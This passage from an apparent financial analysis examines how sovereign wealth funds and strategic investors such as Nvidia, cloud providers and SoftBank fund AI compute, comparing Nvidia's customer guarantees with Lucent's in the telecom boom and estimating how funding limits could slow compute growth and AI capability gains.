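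The risk also varies between states. Saudi Arabia has almost 38 million people and needs its fund to create jobs at home. The Emirates has far fewer citizens to support and can invest more of its money abroad, Steptoe notes. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, with $1.1 trillion, has almost no investments at home, according to AGSI's *The Domestic Considerations of Gulf Sovereign Wealth Funds*. American labs can therefore probably rely more on Abu Dhabi's money than on Riyadh's, although a long war could force Abu Dhabi to spend more at home too.

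## Do strategic investors escape market discipline?

A chip company that invests in a lab can make money overall even if its shares in the lab lose most of their value, because it also profits from the chips the lab buys. This gives suppliers a reason to keep funding compute after ordinary investors stop, one that a sovereign fund with nothing to sell to labs doesn't have. But the suppliers' own shareholders and lenders may not want them to continue.

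### What Nvidia gets back from a customer it funds

Suppose Nvidia pays $10 billion for shares in a lab, and the lab spends all of it on Nvidia chips. If Nvidia's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making the product) is 75%, the chips cost $2.5 billion to make and Nvidia earns $7.5 billion in gross profit. Nvidia has in effect swapped the chips for the shares, so it breaks even if the shares turn out to be worth $2.5 billion.

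Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. It expects 71–72% in the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of its filing. At a 71.5% margin, the shares would have to be worth $2.85 billion, and tax on the profit would add roughly $1.2 billion.

This works only if the investment causes the sale. If the lab would have bought the chips with someone else's money, or another customer would have taken them, Nvidia would have earned the gross profit anyway. The break-even value of the shares is

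break-even value = investment × (1 − margin × share of the sales that are extra)

| Share of the chip sales that are extra | Break-even value at a 74.8% margin | At a 71.5% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2.5bn | $2.9bn |
| 50% | $6.3bn | $6.4bn |
| 25% | $8.1bn | $8.2bn |
| 0% | $10bn | $10bn |

While chips are sold out, Nvidia's investments in AI labs add few chip sales, so it should want a nearly ordinary return on its stakes. It may still invest to stop a lab from moving to a rival's chips. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 Jensen Huang defended the investments by saying it was important that Nvidia's chips run all the top models.

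If demand weakened and chips began to pile up, more of the sales Nvidia funded would be ones it could not have made otherwise. It would then have a stronger reason to fund its customers just as other investors were leaving. But its margin would probably also fall. At a margin of 50%, the shares it received would have to be worth at least $5 billion for it to break even, at a time when lab shares were losing value.

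### Cloud companies that invest in their tenants

Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Anthropic made Amazon its main cloud supplier. Anthropic's prospectus lists up to $15 billion more from Amazon and $20 billion from Google, as well as Anthropic's commitment to spend $121.3 billion on Google's cloud. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, much of it subject to conditions, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $100 billion of Amazon's cloud services over eight years.

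A cloud company gets back less of each dollar it invests than Nvidia does, because it has to pay for chips, buildings and power. If it keeps 35 cents of every dollar of revenue as operating profit, a $10 billion investment that the lab spends on its cloud brings back $3.5 billion, and the shares have to be worth $6.5 billion for the company to break even.

But the contracts are much bigger than the investments. At the same 35% margin, Anthropic's $121.3 billion contract would earn Google about $42 billion. Google could lose its whole $20 billion investment and still break even if slightly under half of that business would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

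That calculation assumes Anthropic keeps paying. Nvidia normally gets paid soon after it delivers the chips, so it keeps the profit even if the lab later fails. A cloud company builds first and collects rent for years. If the lab failed, the cloud company would lose its investment alongside the other shareholders, lose the remaining rent, and have to find a new use for the data centres. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use some of the space themselves, so they are less exposed to a lab's failure than companies that only rent out capacity.

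### Nvidia's stakes and its guarantee for OpenAI

Nvidia put $58.1 billion into AI companies' shares in nine months, almost twelve times as much as a year earlier (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months*). That is more than the roughly $43 billion that all the world's sovereign wealth funds put into technology in 2025, by Global SWF's high count. If the companies had spent all of Nvidia's money on its chips, it would have paid for about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in those months, so most of its sales don't depend on its own investments.

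Nvidia, like the companies' other shareholders, loses money on these shares if their price falls. So far it has mostly gained. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* shows $23.7 billion of gains on shares in the six months to July, equal to a fifth of what the company earned from its operations. Those gains would turn into losses if AI shares kept falling.

Nvidia's largest single promise is a guarantee for OpenAI. SB Energy, a subsidiary of SoftBank, is developing a campus in Ohio where OpenAI will rent space for 20 years and use Nvidia's chips. If OpenAI stops paying, Nvidia will bear the first loss, up to $105 billion. The guarantee covers construction, power supply and transmission lines, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap for 4.25 GW Ohio Data Center*. It takes effect in phases as the buildings become ready, starting in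 Nvidia's 2029 fiscal year, which begins in early 2028. The amount at risk falls as OpenAI pays its rent.

*Nvidia lines up Wall Street for a $500bn AI package* (Dina, 2026) describes earlier talks about a $250 billion guarantee for the full ten-gigawatt site. The final guarantee covers about 4.25 gigawatts at nearly the same amount per gigawatt. Nvidia has an option to support another 3.8 gigawatts, which would add about $94 billion at the same rate.

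Nvidia expects each generation of chips at the site to bring in $150–200 billion of revenue. At a 71.5% margin, that would be $107–143 billion of gross profit, enough to cover the whole guarantee. But someone has to finance the chips first, and Dina reports that Nvidia has also discussed financing about $350 billion of OpenAI's chip purchases. If it did, its profit would depend on OpenAI repaying it, so Nvidia couldn't count on having that profit when OpenAI got into trouble.

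### The $500 billion pool and Helix

In August Nvidia (2026) announced plans with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. The chips would serve as collateral for new debt. According to Gillespie (2026), Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, approached only those six firms and none turned him down.

The firms had signed only memorandums of understanding, and the $500 billion is a target for several separate programmes over an unspecified number of years. On the day of the announcement, Bloomberg's sources could not tell whether all of the money was new.

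Most of the money for the planned $500 billion of projects would come from outside investors, and each firm would decide which projects to fund. Nvidia says in a blog post that it may support the chips' residual value, meaning what they are worth at the end of a lease, for up to 25% of a project. If a project cost $100 million and Nvidia guaranteed a residual value of $25 million, it would pay $15 million if the chips then sold for only $10 million. The investors would bear any other losses, equity holders first. If Nvidia gave the maximum support to all $500 billion of projects, it could owe up to $125 billion.

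That is a much smaller share than Broadcom covers for Anthropic's lenders, so the plan depends more on investors who want an ordinary return. If they stop believing that chips will hold their value, Nvidia will have to promise more or sell fewer chips.

The anchor investors in Helix Digital Infrastructure are a sovereign fund, the Kuwait Investment Authority, and two strategic investors, Nvidia and the American power company Vistra. Zawya's *KKR launches $10bln AI infrastructure company with Nvidia, Vistra* announced the launch. According to The Middle East Observer's *Kuwait Joins Global Race to Finance AI Infrastructure* (2026), KKR set up Helix in 2026 with more than $10 billion of committed capital, and Adam Selipsky, a former head of Amazon's cloud business, runs it.

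If all of Helix's investors hold ordinary shares, they will share the first losses in proportion to what they put in. But they don't need the same return from Helix, because Nvidia can sell chips to its tenants, Vistra can sell them electricity and KKR can earn fees. Kuwait has nothing to sell them, so it has to earn its return from Helix itself or have some national reason to accept less. A project that suits Nvidia may therefore be a poor investment for Kuwait. With 70% debt, the $10 billion would pay for about $33 billion of infrastructure.

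### SoftBank's borrowed money

*SoftBank's Credit Risk Hits Its Highest Since 2009 as OpenAI Growth Stalls* (Faisal, 2026) reports that SoftBank has invested about $64.6 billion in OpenAI, including $10 billion in October, for a stake of roughly 13%. SoftBank valued the stake at $99.6 billion at the end of September, which gives it a large unrealized profit.

SoftBank owns companies that would gain from more data centres, including SB Energy and most of the chip designer Arm. But it has no business like Nvidia's that turns OpenAI's spending into quick profits. Its return depends mainly on the value of OpenAI's shares, and OpenAI has put off going public until at least 2027.

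To raise the money, SoftBank sold $5.8 billion of Nvidia shares in October 2025 and took out a $40 billion short-term loan in March 2026. It also sought a $10 billion loan secured on its OpenAI shares, but the loan shrank to $6 billion because lenders struggled to value a private company, according to 董 in *标普下调甲骨文债券评级，点名OpenAI为“信用风险”*.

SoftBank had a weak credit rating long before it invested in OpenAI. S&P cut SoftBank's rating to below investment grade in 2013, when SoftBank bought the American phone company Sprint. In March 2020 Moody's lowered its rating of SoftBank by two notches, and SoftBank responded by asking the agency to stop rating it. S&P cut SoftBank's rating by another notch in 2023, then reversed that cut a year later.

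By 5 December 2026, insuring SoftBank's debt against default for five years cost 5.85% of the insured amount each year, the highest price since August 2009. If lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default, that price implies about a 39% chance of default within five years. As with CoreWeave, the true chance is probably lower. 凤凰网's *软银CDS升至585个基点创2009年以来新高，OpenAI收入放缓成导火索* (2026) links the rise to OpenAI's stalled revenue and reports that SoftBank's shares had fallen about 60% since June.

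If OpenAI's value falls, SoftBank's shareholders lose first and its lenders next. OpenAI keeps the cash it has already received, but SoftBank may be unable to supply more. SoftBank made its October payment despite falling markets. The cost of insuring SoftBank's debt rose above 5% only on 25 November, so OpenAI may not be affected until it next asks SoftBank for money.

### How much Nvidia could owe

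A contingent obligation is money a company owes only if something else happens, such as a customer's default. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* treats nearly everything Nvidia has promised to pay as a guarantee. Nvidia's own figures from August add up to the same total, but only about a fifth of it is guarantees.

| What Nvidia has promised to pay for | Amount | Does it depend on customers? |
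|---|---|---|
| Components and factory capacity | $279bn | no |
| Cloud services, its own leases, equity investments and capex | $87bn | mostly not |
| Agreements with smaller AI cloud companies | $36bn | partly |
| Data-centre leases it expects to pass on to others | $20bn | yes, it needs someone to take them over |
| Guarantees for other companies | $108.5bn | yes, it pays if they default |
| Total | $530.5bn | |

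Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, arrives at $581 billion, but that figure includes $101 billion of shares that Nvidia already owns. Nvidia could lose that money, but it doesn't owe it to anyone.

The three items that depend on customers total $164.5 billion. Nvidia could cover this with about 14 months of free cash flow at the rate it generated in the first half of its fiscal year, and most of the sum would fall due over many years, if at all. In the third quarter, Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks. If it redirected that money to labs at the same rate, it could invest about $112 billion more a year. That is close to the extra $100 billion a year of sovereign money considered earlier, and it would also delay the financial limit only briefly unless it kept growing.

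Nvidia's purchase commitments to component suppliers are a bigger danger in a slump. They had grown from $279 billion to $390 billion by late October. If customers stopped buying, Nvidia would still owe most of that for parts it could not use. Its shares in labs would also lose value, and it would be more likely to have to pay out on its guarantees. An analyst quoted by Osmonbekov calls the company "double exposed" to a slowdown.

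These purchase promises may also be the most useful way strategic investors contribute to compute growth. Most of the increase up to July was for memory, and firm multi-year orders give memory makers a reason to expand.

Nvidia has also given some customers longer to pay. It took an average of 60 days to collect its bills in the July quarter, up from 45 the quarter before. At its rate of sales, the extra 15 days amounted to about $16 billion of credit. Nvidia said the longer terms went to customers with good credit ratings, so there is little sign yet that it is using them to support weak buyers.

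Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors in August that the risk on its investments was limited. She said labs would account for about a quarter of Nvidia's business in the following year, and that it could redirect equipment to other customers if one partner changed its plans (Fortune, 2026). Redirecting equipment would work well if a single lab failed while chips were scarce, but it would help much less if most customers cut their orders together.

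### Lucent and Nortel lent money to their customers

Lucent, an American telephone equipment maker, also funded its own customers during the telecom boom. By September 2000 it had promised them about $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees, roughly a quarter of its yearly sales. Nortel, its Canadian rival, had promised around $3 billion and had already lent about $1.4 billion.

In 1998 Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, which sold wireless internet connections to offices. Much of the money was for buying Lucent's own equipment. Lucent stopped lending in spring 2001, and Winstar went bankrupt that April, owing Lucent more than $700 million. A bankruptcy judge later found that Lucent had pushed Winstar to buy equipment it didn't need so that Lucent could meet its sales targets. The judge ordered Lucent to return $188 million that Winstar had repaid a few months before the bankruptcy.

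Lucent set aside about $2.2 billion for customer loans and unpaid bills in its 2001 financial year and another $1.3 billion in 2002. Rating agencies cut its debt to junk in June 2001. Nortel took a charge of roughly $750 million for similar losses in the third quarter of 2001. Both companies lost much more from the collapse in sales than from the loans, because many of their customers ran out of money at about the same time.

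Nvidia's guarantees are a similar size relative to its business. At $108.5 billion, they equal about 23% of its annualised revenue in the October quarter. But Nvidia is much better able to survive losses. Lucent's gross margin was around 40%, so it spent about $6 billion making every $10 billion of equipment it sold on credit. Nvidia spends about $2.5 billion making equipment that sells for the same amount. It also made an operating profit of $77.5 billion in the October quarter, which would cover most of its guarantees.

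Nvidia's customers are also stronger than Lucent's were, since hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of its $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue that quarter. But sales to smaller cloud companies, other businesses and governments grew 195% in a year, faster than total data-centre sales. If that continues, Nvidia's customer base will look more like Lucent's.

Lucent's customers had laid far more cable than they could use, whereas AI chips are scarce. Nvidia points out that customers still use its A100 chip commercially six years after its launch, and that the price of renting an H100 for a year rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026. Both facts suggest that lenders could recover something from used chips, but the prices come from a shortage and don't show what a lender would get if several bankrupt companies sold their chips at once. Optical fibre can stay in use for decades, so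 those who bought it cheaply after the telecom bust could wait for demand, but a buyer of used AI chips would have only a few years.

### The same customers stand behind several suppliers

Oracle is already under pressure from investors. In July, S&P lowered its rating to one notch above junk. *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that bond investors were pricing its debt closer to junk. S&P had raised its forecast of Oracle's yearly capex from $60 billion to $95 billion, most of which will take years to earn revenue. It also named OpenAI as a key credit risk, because OpenAI accounted for about half of the $638 billion that customers had contracted to pay Oracle. Some funds can hold only investment-grade bonds and would have to sell Oracle's bonds if its rating fell another notch.

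OpenAI's troubles affect several companies that finance it. In October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was nearly $50 billion, well below the $70 billion that investors had heard. Oracle's shares fell more than 5% that day and CoreWeave's nearly 8%, according to ifeng (凤凰网). When OpenAI's revenue was still flat at the end of November, the cost of insuring SoftBank's debt rose further.

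Axios' *Nvidia's AI revolution will be securitized* (2026) notes that many recent financing deals are based on the assumptions that demand for computing will stay strong and that no lab will find a way to need far fewer chips. If either assumption is wrong, Nvidia, Oracle, SoftBank and their lenders will have less money for the next project. The Bank of England has warned of the same danger from circular financing.

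Strategic money therefore delays market discipline and shifts it onto suppliers' balance sheets more than it removes it. The delay could be long at Nvidia, which still has more cash than it wants to keep, and short at Oracle and SoftBank, which already depend on lenders' patience. A lab that loses one private investor can usually approach another, but OpenAI would find it harder to replace its main suppliers' money, because whatever made one pull back would probably worry the others too.

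## What sovereign money changes in forecasts of compute growth

A forecast of compute growth has to turn dollars into chips:

growth in yearly additions = growth in capex × growth in computing power per dollar

Epoch AI puts the yearly gain in computing power per dollar at 30%. At that rate, if capex grows 70% a year, companies install about 2.2 times as much new computing power each year as the year before (1.7 × 1.3). If capex grows 23% a year, as fast as hyperscalers' operating cash flow, the multiple is 1.6. If investors hold capex flat, it is 1.3.

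The table applies these rates to the world's stock of AI chips, in millions of H100-equivalents. The stock tripled in 2025 to about 20 million, counting all chips sold. The calculation assumes that capex grows 70% in 2026 in every case and that nobody retires old chips.

| Capex growth from 2027 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% a year | 49 | 115 | 259 | 577 |
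| 23% a year | 49 | 97 | 172 | 292 |
| none | 49 | 88 | 138 | 202 |

Even if capital spending stopped growing after 2026, the world's stock of AI computing power would quadruple in three years, because companies would keep buying chips at a record rate and the chips would keep improving. Annual growth would slow from 77% in 2027 to 47% in 2029. A financial limit would therefore be hard to see in compute figures at first, but by the end of 2029 the stock would be about a third of what it would have been if the trend had continued.

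### Why compute grew faster in 2025

In 2025 new installations grew 2.7-fold, not 2.2-fold, while hyperscaler capex grew 70%, so each dollar of capex must have bought about 60% more computing power than in 2024.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, projected two trends that would make computing power grow faster than capex. Dean expected the full cost of an H100-equivalent to fall from $40,000 in 2024 to $25,000 in 2025 as companies switched to newer Nvidia chips, which would give 60% more computing power per dollar. Dean also expected AI servers to take a growing share of capex, with Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spending 83% more on AI servers in 2025 while their total capex rose 42%.

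Either change alone would be enough to explain the 2.7-fold growth. If both had happened in full, installations would have grown about 3.5-fold, so at least one was probably smaller than Dean projected.

Neither change can continue at that rate for long. AI servers can't take more than 100% of capex, and buyers switch to a given generation of chips only once. Shortages may also be slowing the growth in computing power per dollar. Epoch AI noted in May that the price of renting chips had risen about 30% in 2026. If the price of buying chips rose as much, the increase would cancel a year of technical improvement, and 70% more capex would buy only 70% more computing power. State money that arrives during a shortage worsens it, because the money adds to demand before factories can increase supply.

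### How a lab outgrows the industry

Leading labs' computing power can grow faster than the world's total only while they have share left to gain. In Epoch AI's example, two labs' computing power grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, which raises their combined share from 20% to about 80% within five years.

OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of operational compute at the end of 2025, and both have kept growing quickly. OpenAI forecast internally that its data-centre capacity would rise from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year, and its computing power would grow faster because newer chips perform more computation per watt.

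The five-year figure depends on the world's compute stock continuing to triple each year, which is faster than any path in the table above. If the stock grew 2.25-fold a year, roughly what 70% capex growth would produce, the two labs would hold 80% of it in about 29 months. If it grew 1.8-fold, as it might with 23% capex growth, they would take about 21 months. A financial limit on the hyperscalers would therefore leave the labs less time to grow by taking share. Competition from Google, Meta and xAI would shorten that time further.

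Once the labs could no longer increase their share of the world's AI compute, their compute could grow fourfold a year only if the world's did too. Epoch AI calculates that capex would then have to more than double every year. It would have to triple if computing power per dollar rose 30% a year, and grow 2.5-fold even at the 60% gain of 2025. Growing 2.5-fold a year from $1 trillion in 2027, capex would reach $2.5 trillion in 2028, $6.3 trillion in 2029 and $15.6 trillion in 2030, slightly more than all the assets of the world's sovereign wealth funds. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI began to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

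### How much a slowdown would delay AI's abilities

METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, tracks their time horizon, which is the length of software task that a system completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. METR (2026) found the same rate when it re-estimated recent systems on a revised set of tasks.

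Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen to this trend if compute grew more slowly. In their theory, the time horizon, Y, depends on training compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, A:

Y = F(A × C)

Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which use compute, E:

yearly gain in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

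Here λ describes how much extra experiments help, and β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. When E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. If labs divide their compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, then

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

where γ is the effect of training compute on the horizon when algorithms stay the same. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, because a lab with less compute has both smaller training runs and fewer experiments.

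The theory requires γ to be constant. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family includes models of several sizes trained with nearly the same methods, so the differences between them mostly reflect compute. For most models, Whitfill and colleagues inferred the time horizon from scores on other tests. They also measured Llama's directly, but less carefully than METR usually does.

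A single value of γ fitted the 30 data points well. It explained 91% of the variation within each combination of family and test, and 95% after adjusting for larger models that had too little training text for their size. The estimate was about 0.45, which means ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. But the largest models did slightly worse than the fitted line predicted, and Whitfill and colleagues don't treat evidence from two families as decisive.

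The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, reported by The Information in September 2025, and assumes that compute then keeps growing at the 2029–30 rate. OpenAI's compute stays close to its past trend until about 2028 and grows more slowly after that. As a result, AI systems would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. They would reach an 80% success rate seven years later than on the old trend.

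Longer tasks and higher reliability are delayed more because AI reaches them later, when compute is already growing slowly. If γ falls as compute increases, as it may have for the largest models, AI reaches week-long tasks at 50% reliability seven years late instead of two.

OpenAI's research compute and its time horizon grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025, so in this theory a lab's horizon grows about as fast as its compute. As a rough estimate, once growth has settled down, a lab with a constant share of the world's chips would double its horizon every 10 or 11 months if capex grew 70% a year. Doubling would take about 18 months with 23% growth and about 32 months with flat capex.

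Whitfill and colleagues don't ask whether anyone will fund OpenAI's plan. Growth under the plan slows after 2028, so this year's results can't test the forecast delays. Investors could stop funding it sooner, and OpenAI's annualised revenue was already about 20% below plan in November 2026.

### Can AI speed up research without more compute?

The theory deliberately rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster without more chips. It assumes that experiment compute is the only input to better algorithms, so AI systems that do researchers' work don't speed up algorithmic progress. That assumption looks much less safe than it did in November 2025.

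In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. At the old rate it would have reached about seven hours by November 2026, but public systems reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year. If horizons grew only as fast as compute, a tenfold annual rise would require compute to grow much faster than that.

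Time horizon measurements are noisy for long tasks. Cotra (2026) described an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Labs may also have lengthened horizons by moving compute into reinforcement learning. Whitfill and colleagues' theory doesn't cover such a shift, which would boost progress only while reinforcement learning's share of compute could keep rising.

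*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises more direct evidence, which METR gathered inside Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was not part of the investigation. Capabilities at Anthropic advanced about twice as fast from October 2025 to October 2026 as in the previous twelve months, and METR's investigators thought AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times for the speed-up.

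Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra calculates how much AI must be helping researchers to produce a twofold speed-up. Capabilities depend on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, doubling progress with the same compute takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as research speeds up, so Cotra guesses that AI now makes researchers about ten times as productive.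 Anthropic's staff put the figure at around 12.

An appendix to Whitfill and colleagues' paper adds human researchers to the theory. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Under the appendix's estimates, if capex stayed flat, horizons would lengthen at only about a third of the old pace with ordinary hiring, but at about the old pace if AI made research labour grow tenfold a year.

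The formula requires research labour to grow tenfold every year, so a single tenfold gain isn't enough. AI systems that do research also run on chips, so labs can't multiply them freely when compute is scarce. But if research labour can grow anywhere near that fast, a financial limit on compute or a refusal by states to invest would delay advances in AI's abilities by much less than Whitfill and colleagues forecast.

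Labs would probably still want all the chips they could get. Dean expected a leading lab to devote 6% of its compute to research experiments in 2026 and 35% by late 2027, because once AI does much of the research, experiments limit progress more than a shortage of researchers does.

Investors may care more about how well AI does paid work than about its test scores. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the time horizons implied by public test scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. At 80% reliability, the implied horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's data showed and 41 times as long as Google's. If customers see a similar gap, revenue could disappoint investors even while test scores rise quickly.

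### How forecasts have treated investment

Compute forecasts have usually treated investors as a single group or taken spending as given. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, an early forecast of when AI would transform the economy, assumed that a developer would spend at most about $1 billion on a training run in 2025, with that limit doubling every two years until it reached about 1% of US GDP.

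A 2023 model by Epoch AI comes closest of these forecasts to including a financial limit. It starts with a training run that costs $61 million in 2023 and lets spending grow until it approaches a maximum share of world output. Epoch AI was very unsure of that maximum and gave a range of 0.0137% to 1.46%, or about $16 billion to $1.7 trillion in the 2023 world economy.

Epoch AI's 2024 study of the physical limits on scaling found that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. But Epoch AI said that developers would have to be willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars, and it did not thoroughly analyze whether they would.

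Dean based the forecast on the supply of chips, assuming that fast-growing AI revenue would justify the spending. Dean projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year and the leading lab's share of it about 1.5-fold, so the leading lab's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year.

| Forecast | Assumption about money | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | $1bn for the largest run in 2025, then 1.4-fold growth a year | about $500m for a recent frontier run; costs growing 3.5-fold a year |
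| Epoch AI, 2023, first version | growth of 34–91% a year, or $110–220m by 2025 | about $500m |
| Epoch AI, 2023, revised that October | growth of 146–246% a year, or $370–730m by 2025 | about $500m |
| Dean, 2025 | leading lab's compute bill: $16bn in 2025, $40bn in 2026 | OpenAI: about $16bn, then $50bn planned |
| Dean, 2025 | world AI data-centre spending: $600bn in 2026 | approaching $1tn a year |

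Cotra's starting figure was too high, though of the right order of magnitude, and Cotra then assumed far too little growth. Epoch AI's first version also underestimated spending growth. It used the trend for the very largest training runs, while the revision used all significant runs. Dean's forecasts were close for the leading lab's spending in 2025 and for the world's stock of chips, predicting 18 million H100-equivalents when about 20 million had been sold. But total AI spending approached $1 trillion a year in 2026, a year earlier than Dean forecast.

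Earlier forecasts mostly underestimated how much investors would pay, at least after the first few years. That is a reason to be cautious about predicting an early financial limit, but it doesn't rule one out, and the sums involved were much smaller then.

None of these forecasts models sovereign money separately. Dean breaks down the world's chips by owner and user, but not the money by type of investor. In Epoch AI's 2023 model, state money could raise the maximum share of world output that developers spend. If spending triples every year until it reaches that maximum, doubling the maximum would delay that point by seven or eight months.

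The state money missing from forecasts is small compared with their other errors. Dean's estimate of world spending in 2026 was too low by up to $400 billion, four times the extra $100 billion a year of state money considered earlier. A forecaster who modelled sovereign funds perfectly but made Dean's errors about hyperscalers and private investors would still be wrong by nearly as much.

### How many months state money could add

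The next table starts with two of the capex paths above, which begin at $730 billion in 2026, and adds state money from 2027 onward. The last column shows how much longer the world would take to reach the same stock without that money.

| State money from 2027 | Other capex | Stock at end of 2029 (million H100-equivalents) | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | grows 23% a year | 292 | none |
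| $100bn a year | grows 23% a year | 313 | about 1 month |
| $100bn a year plus 70% debt | grows 23% a year | 362 | about 4 months |
| enough, with 70% debt, to restore 70% growth | grows 23% a year | 577 | about 16 months |
| none | flat | 202 | none |
| $100bn a year | flat | 223 | about 3 months |
| $100bn a year plus 70% debt | flat | 272 | about 10 months |

If other capex grows 23%, the time gained from $100 billion a year of sovereign money peaks around 2029 and then shrinks. The gain is largest, at ten months, if private spending stops growing altogether, but lenders would then be least likely to supply the $233 billion a year that the 70% debt share requires. Without that debt, the gain would be three months.

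Restoring growth to 70% would gain much more time, but the states would have to increase their contribution more than sixfold between 2027 and 2029.

These estimates are probably too high. They assume that every state dollar adds to total spending and that factories can supply the chips at the usual price. They also assume that $730 billion paid for all the computing power the world added in 2026. If the true cost was nearer $1 trillion, each state dollar bought about a quarter less computing power, and the gains shrink accordingly. By the high count, sovereign funds put $43 billion into technology in 2025. That much state money would gain about half a month on the 23% path, even if all of it bought new chips.

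In Whitfill and colleagues' theory, getting the same compute a few months earlier brings AI's abilities forward by about the same amount of time. Four months is small compared with the four-year delay they forecast for month-long tasks. If advances in AI are speeding up AI research, getting compute a month earlier could bring progress forward by more or less than a month.

State money can extend compute growth for longer at one lab than worldwide. Suppose OpenAI's compute budget stopped growing at the $50 billion planned for 2026, and MGX gave it all of the $10 billion a year that MGX plans to invest. OpenAI could then spend 20% more, equal to about two months of growth at its recent pace of threefold a year. If it received $100 billion a year instead, it could triple its budget, equal to a full year of growth. OpenAI would still need to find chips to rent, and while they are sold out, it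 would have to outbid other users for most of them.
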